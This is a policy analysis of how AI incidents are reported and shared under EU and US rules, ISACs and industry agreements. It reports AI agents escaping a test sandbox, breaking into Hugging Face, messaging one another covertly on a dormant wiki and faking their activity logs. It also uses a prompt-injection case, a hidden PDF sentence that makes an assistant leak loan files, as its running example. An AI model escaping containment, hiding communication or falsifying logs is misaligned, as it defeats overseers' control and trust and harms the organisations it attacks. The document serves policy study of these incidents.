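The bank has to decide whether the incident is "major" under DORA. One test is whether someone gained malicious, unauthorised access to systems that support critical services, which the bank's lawyers could dispute because its own assistant sent the files. If the incident is major, the bank has four hours to notify its financial supervisor. It also has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about the loan applicants' data. It may have a further duty once Article 73 applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft guidance, organisations that use a high-risk system should inform its provider of a serious incident within 24 hours, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

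The Munich hospital reports the leak to a data protection authority and, if the leak is significant, to the national cybersecurity authority under Germany's version of NIS2. The Kenyan hospital must report to Kenya's data commissioner, generally within 72 hours, if the leak creates a real risk of harm. None of the EU authorities has to contact Kenya.

The reporting duties of the company that supplied the assistant depend on how it sells the assistant. If customers install it, the Cyber Resilience Act applies, and the supplier has 24 hours to warn the response team and ENISA that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The act generally does not cover a purely online service, but the supplier may come under NIS2 if it counts as a cloud provider. Otherwise, it may have to tell only the customers whose personal data it processes.

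The American developer of the underlying model is in the best position to warn everyone, but it may not have to report the incident to any regulator. SB 53 does not apply because nobody has died. Article 55 would apply if the leak of personal data counted as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, which it might, but it is hard to argue that a few leaked loan files are a "serious" incident. If the bank's filter had caught the sentence, almost none of these duties would have applied, even though the sentence would have been just as dangerous to the next organisation.

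Responding quickly can also conflict with preserving evidence. Article 73 bars a provider from altering a system in ways that could hamper a later investigation until it has informed the authorities. Freshfields lists examples of such changes from the draft guidance, including replacing the affected components and modifying log files. A provider that wants to block the sentence immediately would have to report first, which is manageable if the initial report can be short.

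### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the break-in, but Hugging Face had to defend itself as it would against a human intruder. The case shows in unusual detail who learned what, and when.

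According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the first warning sign in late May, when it noticed that an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. They repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and within days the agents had reached Hugging Face.

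Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. The announcement probably helped by giving them something to compare with their logs. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sign.

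In its first announcement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) says it then reported previously unknown flaws to the company whose software the models had exploited, and notified the owners of other services where the models had used exposed credentials. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

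Other developers learned about the incident from the public announcement. They had good reason to want more detail, because they also test models for hacking ability, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were asking OpenAI for details. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the details for others to study. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Government AI security institutes that run similar tests could have used it too, as could every customer of the software through which the models escaped.

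METR and Redwood published their own findings the same day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. That left a gap for other defenders, who would want to know why the signs in May did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

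### Why California received no report

At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The statute excludes only deception by a model in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception, which is narrower than KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that the faked logs were reportable deception, but it would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

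A stricter deadline alone would have changed little, and the event that triggered the report mattered far more. New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, would have fallen on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI had already gone public by then. If the law had instead required a report within 15 days of a model first reaching the internet without permission, which happened in late May, the report would have been due in mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. Even that report would have helped Hugging Face only if the state had understood its importance and warned the platforms that such a model might attack.

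The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The company's leaders had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to get the information through an investigation. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his further allegation that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responds that it has published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.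 The court has not yet ruled. A company that expects a penalty will have its lawyers check every sentence it gives the state, so an investigation is a poor source of quick warnings.

### What reached Brussels

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the EU of their incidents before these became public, according to a reposted news story, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The repost is a weak source for the timing, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

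It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which supports a duty to report if OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market by then. A developer would have a stronger argument for not reporting an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

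The same Next Web article describes a second case, in which OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, posted about 18,000 times and used it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but it has no obvious category for a model that merely behaves in unintended ways.

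In a third case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI sent no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact can be faster than a formal report, but it leaves officials with less information to compare with later cases.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said such requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the office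 had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient.

These powers can get the AI Office much more information than voluntary disclosure would. Incomplete answers can lead to fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act permits the office to warn Hugging Face's competitors or a developer outside the EU about what it learns, within the limits of confidentiality, but does not require it to.

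### A common format and a single entry point

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, how severe the harm was and who suffered it. The framework is voluntary, but the Commission says in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with it wherever possible.

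If the German and Kenyan authorities both used the OECD's common reporting framework, an analyst who saw both reports could notice that similar assistants had leaked documents in the same week. The analyst would still need permission to see the reports, even if they were written on a common form. The OECD designed the framework for AI harms of every kind, so someone could fill in each mandatory field without recording the hidden sentence. The framework should be more useful for counting incidents and spotting trends than for stopping an attack in progress. Technical vocabularies for attacks could supply some of the missing detail.

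The Commission proposed a different remedy in November 2025. A company would report once, through an entry point run by ENISA, and the system would send the report to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and two other laws, but not the AI Act. It builds on the platform for the Cyber Resilience Act.

The entry point is part of a wider bill, separate from the AI amendment that took effect in July 2026, and this bill needs its own approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Under the Commission's text, companies would not have to use the entry point until 18 months after the bill enters into force, so they are unlikely to be able to rely on it before 2028.

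A single entry point would save the German bank time during an incident, because its security staff could fill in one form instead of several, but it would not allow any more authorities to read the report. The same bill would require GDPR notifications only for breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The higher threshold would spare companies many trivial reports, but data protection authorities would hear about fewer small leaks, which are sometimes the first sign of a new attack. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for spies, so ENISA would have to protect it unusually well.

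The AI Act already removes some duplicate reporting. If providers of certain high-risk systems must report incidents under an equivalent EU law, they need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance explains how this works alongside other EU duties. This reduces providers' paperwork, but the AI authority may never learn of an attack unless another authority forwards the report.

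### A federal duty in the United States

In the US, a single federal reporting duty could replace several state ones. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to weights and loss of control over a model would count, even if nobody was hurt.

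This bill would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. It might also have covered the first unauthorised internet access in May, depending on how officials interpret "loss of control". But it requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and leaves further requirements to later regulations. It also gives the officials who receive the reports no funding and no power to demand documents. A short notice that a model escaped would alert the department but would not help Hugging Face work out what to look for.

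The bill would override state rules on incident reporting, including those in California and New York. Developers would benefit from reporting to a single federal office. But if that office were slow or understaffed, no state could impose its own reporting duty.

One report could also satisfy both federal and state duties. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a provision under which New York's regulator can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. The developer would then send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it. California's law contains a similar mechanism. With a suitable federal standard, all three governments could receive the same report, but the two states would get only the information that standard requires.

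### New York's route to other states

A state can act without waiting for Congress by sharing the reports it already receives. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use financial regulators' existing platform as a secure channel to other states. New York is well placed to do this because its reports go to the Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), which mainly supervises banks and insurers and so already handles confidential company records.

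The plan is cheap and could start soon after the law takes effect in January 2027. Officials in a state with no AI law of its own could see reports that they have no power to demand. New York might receive few incident reports, because the triggers are so narrow. But large developers must also send the regulator regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Narayan stresses that some of the most consequential risks may arise inside companies before a model is released. A summary can describe such a risk before anyone is hurt, so it could be more useful to another state than a report on a disaster.

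The platform would connect regulators, but many of them could do little with a report about an AI model. A financial supervisor in a small state may have no staff who understand it. California's reports go to an emergency services office, which would need access to a system built for financial regulators. Developers, hospitals and model hosts such as Hugging Face would still receive nothing unless one of the states wrote a version it could release to them. Adding recipients would also increase the chance of a leak, and developers might respond by writing vaguer summaries. If a federal law replaced the incident reporting required by New York's RAISE Act, the state would have fewer documents to share.

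### The case for separate reports

Regulators ask for different incident reports because they make different decisions. A data protection authority decides whether people whose records leaked need a warning. A financial supervisor judges whether a bank can keep making payments, so it needs to hear within hours, before anyone knows the cause. An authority that may order a dangerous AI system off the market needs evidence of what caused the harm, which can take two weeks to establish. A single combined report would either reach the financial supervisor too late or lack the evidence the market authority needs.

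Separation also protects the organisation that reports and the people in its files. A hospital that asks a response team for help should not have to worry that everything it says will go straight to a regulator that can fine it. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But such assurances cannot stop a customer from suing if the report becomes public. Patients also have no reason to want their names in a file that many agencies can open.

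These reasons justify separate decisions and separate files on the people and companies involved, but they are much weaker reasons to keep the description of the attack with one authority. The hidden sentence, its position in the PDF, what the assistant did and how staff noticed would be the same in every report the bank files. The bank could write that part once, without customers' names, mark it for release to other defenders, and send the legal parts only to the authorities that need them.

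US aviation has worked in a similar way since the 1970s. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and publishes lessons for other pilots. The aviation regulator keeps separate powers to investigate and penalise.

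## How much of the failure to share is caused by the rules

A law that permits sharing doesn't give a company a reason to share. A developer may keep quiet about an attack because a warning would help a competitor, embarrass it in front of its customers or take up staff time. Other companies may not want the warning if most earlier ones were useless. If these reasons explain most of the failure to share, changing the rules will achieve little.

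### Why a company may prefer only to receive

Sharing can fail even when no law stands in its way. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show this with a model of two firms that each spend money on security. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is what a breach would cost firm 1, and P₁ is the probability of a breach. The other firm spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of the resulting knowledge. P₁ falls as firm 1 spends more or receives more knowledge.

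In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that each firm would spend $10 million if it received nothing. The model then gives these budgets:

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Both spend $6.7 million | Firm 1 spends $10 million, firm 2 $5 million |
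| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends $5 million, firm 2 $10 million | Both spend $10 million |

Both firms are equally safe in all four cases. Mutual sharing saves each of them $3.3 million, but a firm that only receives saves $5 million, because the other firm, receiving nothing, has to do more research of its own, and half of the results reach the first firm for free.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share without some added incentive. In their model, though, a firm loses nothing by sharing if the other stays silent, since it spends $10 million either way. But the model leaves out the cost of sending a warning, and even a small legal bill would make silence cheaper for that firm.

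As a remedy, the same paper suggests that a sharing body could charge each member for the other's actual losses and pay each a fixed subsidy, so that each would want to prevent breaches at both. The body would need to know how much each member could lose and how far extra spending would reduce that member's risk, which AI developers would struggle to estimate even for themselves.

Free-riding is a bigger problem for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Red-team results and defensive methods cost money to produce, so a developer can save by waiting for a competitor to produce them. An indicator, such as a network address, is a by-product of an attack that has already happened, and a competitor that receives one is unlikely to cut its research budget as a result.

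*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. In its model, two rivals decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost", because news of a breach may get out and drive customers away. Sharing also makes customers trust the rival more, which can help the firm that shares, because a rival with stronger demand raises its prices and this lets the firm raise its own.

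Firms in this model share some information but never all of it. This result depends on the assumption that leakage costs start low and eventually outweigh the benefit. Larger firms share more, and so do firms whose products are close substitutes. Frontier developers are large and sell similar products, so by this model they should share more than most companies. But if sharing made customers warier of the rival too, the firms would share nothing, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for AI.

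Part of what firms gain from sharing comes from higher prices, which might concern a competition authority. But Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms still share less than a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would want.

Neither paper tests its model on data. Gordon and colleagues do cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC.

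### When legal protection changes the decision

A company that considers only its own interests will share if

B > C_law + C_rival + C_leak,

where B is what it expects to gain, after paying for staff time. The three costs are the expected legal cost, the advantage it gives to competitors, and the expected damage if the information gets out. Legal protection reduces only the first cost. It can therefore change the decision only if B is larger than the other two costs together but smaller than all three.

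Two hypothetical cases, with invented figures, show the difference. In the first, a developer considers sending a competitor the network addresses and prompt hashes from a distillation campaign. In the second, it considers sending an expensive new defence against jailbreaks. Each carries a 1 percent risk of a $20 million lawsuit, which is an expected cost of $200,000. Legal protection would remove nine-tenths of that cost.

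| | Addresses and hashes | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the developer | 200 | 300 |
| Legal cost | 200 | 200 |
| Competitive cost | 30 | 2,000 |
| Leakage cost | 20 | 500 |
| Net result without protection | −50 | −2,400 |
| Net result with protection | +130 | −2,220 |

Protection changes the first decision because the competitor can send back a similar list and neither company loses much. Sharing the defence would lose the developer $2.2 million even with complete immunity, because the defence is one of the reasons customers choose its model. Other companies and their customers might gain far more than that, but the developer doesn't count their gain. A payment, a legal duty or something equally valuable in return could persuade it to share.

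Companies don't always calculate like this. Amy Shuart of Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, expected the end of the 2015 Sharing Act (CISA 2015) to move decisions about sharing from the head of security to the general counsel (CyberScoop, *Here’s what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*). A general counsel pays more attention to the risk of a lawsuit than to the benefit of sharing, so legal risk may affect the decision more than its expected cost suggests.

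### A system that shrank while the law was in force

The 2015 Sharing Act applied without a break for almost ten years. It required the government to build a system that passes indicators between companies and government agencies by computer. That system, Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in 2016. It was free to use and run by the agency CISA. If legal risk had been the main obstacle to sharing, the system should have grown.

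The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited it several times. For the latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the auditors interviewed agency staff, checked samples of indicators and used the agency's own counts. They also asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all of them private organisations, so the counts are better evidence than the participants' opinions.

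| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system. The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on poor recruitment. CISA had no outreach strategy, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the system without explaining why. That pause cannot explain most of the loss, because half the participants had already left by 2021.

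The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so the total probably counts the same items twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

The private participants who replied found the system useful. But CISA officials told the auditors that users had trouble finding indicators relevant to their industry, and that some avoided unsorted data. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing.

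Other agencies had similar complaints. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reviewed federal sharing in 2023 and 2024. A Treasury security team said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Commerce Department often couldn't tell whether an indicator was still relevant. Officials elsewhere wanted more analysts, more training and better tools.

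Some of the barriers in that review are rules, especially classification. The Justice Department also reported that some companies still thought sharing could raise antitrust problems, although the act had exempted such sharing since 2015. A legal exemption evidently doesn't help if a company's lawyers don't trust it or don't know about it. The review doesn't rank the barriers, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

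These audits are strong evidence that legal protection alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence that it is useless. Companies may have shared more with each other directly, which the counts would not include, and the system might have shrunk even further without the law.

CISA told the auditors in 2025 that it had no near-term plan to close the system, which costs about $1 million a month. It promised to finish weighing the costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, and planned to fold the system into a broader platform if it decided to keep it. In October 2026 Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the agency was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to staff and funding cuts.

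### What happened when the protection lapsed

The lapses of the act offer a rough natural experiment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives the dates of two. The first lasted about six weeks, from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and the second several days after 30 January 2026.

Before the first lapse, people widely repeated a forecast that sharing would fall by 80 to 90 percent. It appears to come from Emily Park, a Democratic staffer on the Senate homeland security committee. CyberScoop reports that Park told an event in July 2025 to expect "roughly, potentially, if this expires, maybe an 80 to 90% reduction". Park was referring to "raw flows" of information and gave no calculation in the quoted remarks. CyberScoop called the figure high compared with other warnings, and noted that some of the organisations issuing warnings benefited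 from the law.

Others dropped most of this caution when they repeated the number. Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) attributes an estimate of 80 percent to "some analysts and political staffers". In Security Magazine, an executive at the security company Imprivata said policymakers were warning that "we could lose as much as 90% of those alerts". Losing alerts is much worse than losing raw data, because many raw indicators are duplicates or out of date. Automated Indicator Sharing had already lost 93 percent of its volume while the law was in force, so even a fall as large as Park predicted would not have proved that the law was responsible.

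Daniel's own view is more informative because it changed. In August 2025, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) warned that failing to renew the act would harm cybersecurity considerably. Fourteen months later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding it. He wants the act renewed, so his report of little change is more believable than a report of collapse would have been.

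New organisations may depend on the law more because they still have to negotiate their agreements. In *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015* (Friedman, 2025), the industry representative Ari Schwartz recalls that before 2015 sharing groups often debated antitrust and privacy terms for months, and in extreme cases for years. A group that settled those terms long ago can keep working through a six-week lapse in the law. Sharing between AI developers is much newer, so discouraging newcomers could matter more for attacks on AI than Daniel's general impression suggests.

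The evidence from the lapses is still weak. There seem to be no public counts of sharing before, during and after them, and the inspectors general's figures end with 2024. Daniel's remark covers a whole year, during most of which short extensions kept the law in force. He also can't easily observe organisations that never approached a sharing group.

Companies also had reason to expect that Congress would soon restore the law and cover the gap, as one of Peters's bills proposed. The renewal did apply back to 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The companies' behaviour over those six weeks is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if the protection ended for good.

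Other events make the comparison harder still. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing by federal agencies whatever the law allowed. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had abolished a council where companies and officials could discuss security without the usual open-meeting and public-records rules. FDD, a think tank that wants stronger legal protection, reports in *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) that oil and gas leaders then withheld a working group's findings from the government because they no longer knew what they could safely share. This is a clearer example of legal uncertainty stopping an exchange than anything from the lapses, though it is only one case. FDD also reports that during the first lapse some companies said they would keep sharing and others declined to answer.

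The lapses are evidence against the forecast that sharing would almost stop, but they don't rule out a smaller fall, or a larger one after a permanent repeal. For AI, the rules are most likely to be the main obstacle when competitors want to start exchanging information that takes little effort to produce and helps them both, such as the signs of a distillation campaign. The Frontier Model Forum's members blamed antitrust for their caution about sharing those signs. Rivalry and free-riding probably explain more of the failure to share test results and defences that take a lot of effort to produce. Neither explanation fits the Kenyan hospital, which misses the warning because the developer doesn't know the hospital exists.

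### Reasons to keep some differences

It may be worth keeping different versions of a rule, even one that obstructs sharing, because nobody yet knows the best way to collect reports about attacks on AI. California and New York will have different deadlines for reporting much the same incidents, so over time regulators could learn whether the shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or only less informative reports.

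They can learn this only if both states publish comparable results. With few reportable incidents a year, a useful comparison could take a long time. The argument therefore supports different deadlines and triggers but not incompatible definitions, which would make the results hard to compare.

Different channels can also serve different users. Treasury's security team chose to receive CISA's indicators through a commercial service instead of Automated Indicator Sharing, and in May 2024 the department started a separate feed for financial institutions. A bank that needs warnings about its industry may get more from such a feed than from a national system. But a separate feed for each industry could leave the hospital unaware of an attack that banks already recognise, unless the feeds' operators pass on anything that affects both industries.

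The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has asked CISA to assess whether its mix of central and distributed information sharing is the best one, and whether to retire some methods. MeriTalk's *GAO Adds Improving CISA Info Sharing to Priority Recs List* reports that the Department of Homeland Security agreed. The government has been running several systems without knowing which combination works best.

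Information held in a central store can also leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a US centre that collected reports of software flaws. In one, a security company cut ties with CERT, claiming that it had passed the company's findings to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

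Supporters of a central system can reply that many small stores also give attackers many places to break into, some poorly defended. A central operator could afford better security and keep less data, for example by holding only an index of who knows about an attack while the details stay with their owners. These points answer much of the objection to storing addresses and short descriptions of attacks centrally. The case for separate storage remains strong for unrepaired flaws and working jailbreaks, because a single theft from a central store could expose many companies.

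The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups opposed the 2015 Sharing Act when Congress debated it, because they feared that companies would hand personal data to intelligence and police agencies. The act lets the government prosecute certain crimes using information that companies shared for defence.

The record from 2023 and 2024 is partly reassuring. Officials at all seven bodies in the inspectors general's review said they knew of no harm to anyone's privacy or civil liberties, and senior prosecutors who review hacking cases could not recall using the shared information as evidence. But these are the agencies' own statements, the Justice Department doesn't track such use, and a person whose data an agency misused might never find out. The items exchanged were also mostly technical indicators, such as network addresses, so the record is a fair argument for letting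 companies send the government that kind of data but little evidence of what would happen if they sent people's conversations with a chatbot.

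## Sharing centres for companies and government agencies

The American developer would not need to know that the Kenyan hospital exists if both belonged to an organisation that passes warnings between its members. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged the companies that run American banks, power grids and other essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks opened the first one in 1999.

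### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs are non-profit bodies that companies in one industry join and pay for. The annual fee usually rises with a member's size. It funds analysts, a secure website and meetings where the members' security staff get to know each other.

Suppose the German bank belongs to a financial ISAC and finds the hidden sentence in the PDF. Its staff send the centre the sentence, a description of what the assistant did and the outside address that received the documents. An analyst at the centre removes the bank's name, checks whether other members have seen anything similar and adds advice on what to search for. The centre then sends the warning by email or through an automated feed. If a second bank reports the same sentence, the analyst can tell everyone that two separate members have seen it without naming either, which wouldn't be possible if the reports were fully anonymous.

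Each warning carries a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need it |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
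| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The choice of label matters for AI because developers have many customers. A developer that receives a warning marked AMBER may share it with the companies that use its model, but not if the warning is marked AMBER+STRICT. The labels control who may read a warning, but not how readers use it. A developer could respect the label on a competitor's test results and still use them to plan its own products, unless a separate agreement forbids it.

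ISACs also connect companies with government. Some of their staff hold security clearances, so agencies can brief them on classified threats, but the staff can't repeat the details to members who lack clearance. A centre can also pass a member's report to the government without naming the member. American ISACs exchange warnings with each other through the National Council of ISACs. A bank's warning could reach hospitals this way, if someone at the financial centre realises that hospitals use similar assistants.

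### What has to change for AI

The ISAC model suits an industry with many similar companies that face similar attacks. With AI, a few developers hold most of the knowledge, and the organisations that use their models work in every industry. Six developers could share with each other through 15 bilateral agreements. If 10,000 other organisations used their models, connecting each developer to each user would take 60,000 links, while a centre would need only 10,006. So developers can share among themselves without a centre, but sharing with the organisations that use their models would be difficult without one.

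Anonymity is harder to protect in a small group. Removing a bank's name from a report is usually enough to hide it among thousands of other banks. But if one of six developers reports a flaw in its own model, the other five may recognise the model from its behaviour.

The analysts would need new skills and equipment too. To find out whether a jailbreak threatens more than one product, someone has to try it on several companies' models, and the developers' terms of service may forbid this. An AI centre would therefore need the developers' permission, money to run the tests and staff who can interpret results that vary from one attempt to the next.

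The centre would also have to decide who receives a working attack. Sending an unpatched jailbreak to 10,000 organisations would almost certainly leak it. The centre could give developers the full text and send everyone else only the signs to look for in their logs. But the German bank needs the exact hidden sentence to search for it, so the centre would have to make an exception for attacks that defenders can block by matching the text.

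### What American channels offer

The United States has several channels that carry, or could carry, warnings about attacks on AI.

| Channel | Who may join | What they share | Legal cover | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing (October 2024) | Anyone may submit a report; MITRE considers contributors for membership | Technical incident reports without names | No special protection | A working exchange |
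| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | Companies and agencies that work with CISA | Incidents and flaws in AI systems | The 2015 Sharing Act, when in force | Checklists and procedures |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Six American developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | A contract, and the 2015 Sharing Act where it applies | Shared jailbreaks, safety protocols and test data |
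| AI-ISAC (proposed July 2025) | Undecided | Threats to AI security | Undecided | A draft memo |
| ANCHOR-CI (2026) | Government and infrastructure operators | Discussions of cyber and physical threats | Less than its predecessor offered | A formal structure for meetings |
| White House clearinghouse (July 2026) | AI developers and providers of essential services | Software flaws that AI systems find | Probably the 2015 Sharing Act | A launch |

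The Frontier Model Forum has made the most progress. In July 2023 its founders gave it the task of setting up an information-sharing mechanism, and its members signed an agreement 20 months later. For part of that time, their experts and lawyers were defining what the companies could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company is not a member, nor is any developer based outside the United States.

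Unlike the traffic-light labels, the agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all solely for safety or security, such as improving filters, designing tests and planning for incidents. It would be hard to check whether members obey this rule, because a developer that trains its model on a competitor's jailbreaks may improve the model in other ways too.

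The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its updates don't give the number of items shared, how quickly they arrived or how many attacks they stopped. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange warnings every day or a few documents a year. Antitrust worries had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation.

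Neither the German bank nor the Kenyan hospital can join. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to include governments. It defends the narrow scope by arguing that people who work on the same risks can exchange what they need. That is a good reason to keep the full text of attacks within a small group, but it doesn't settle who should warn everyone else.

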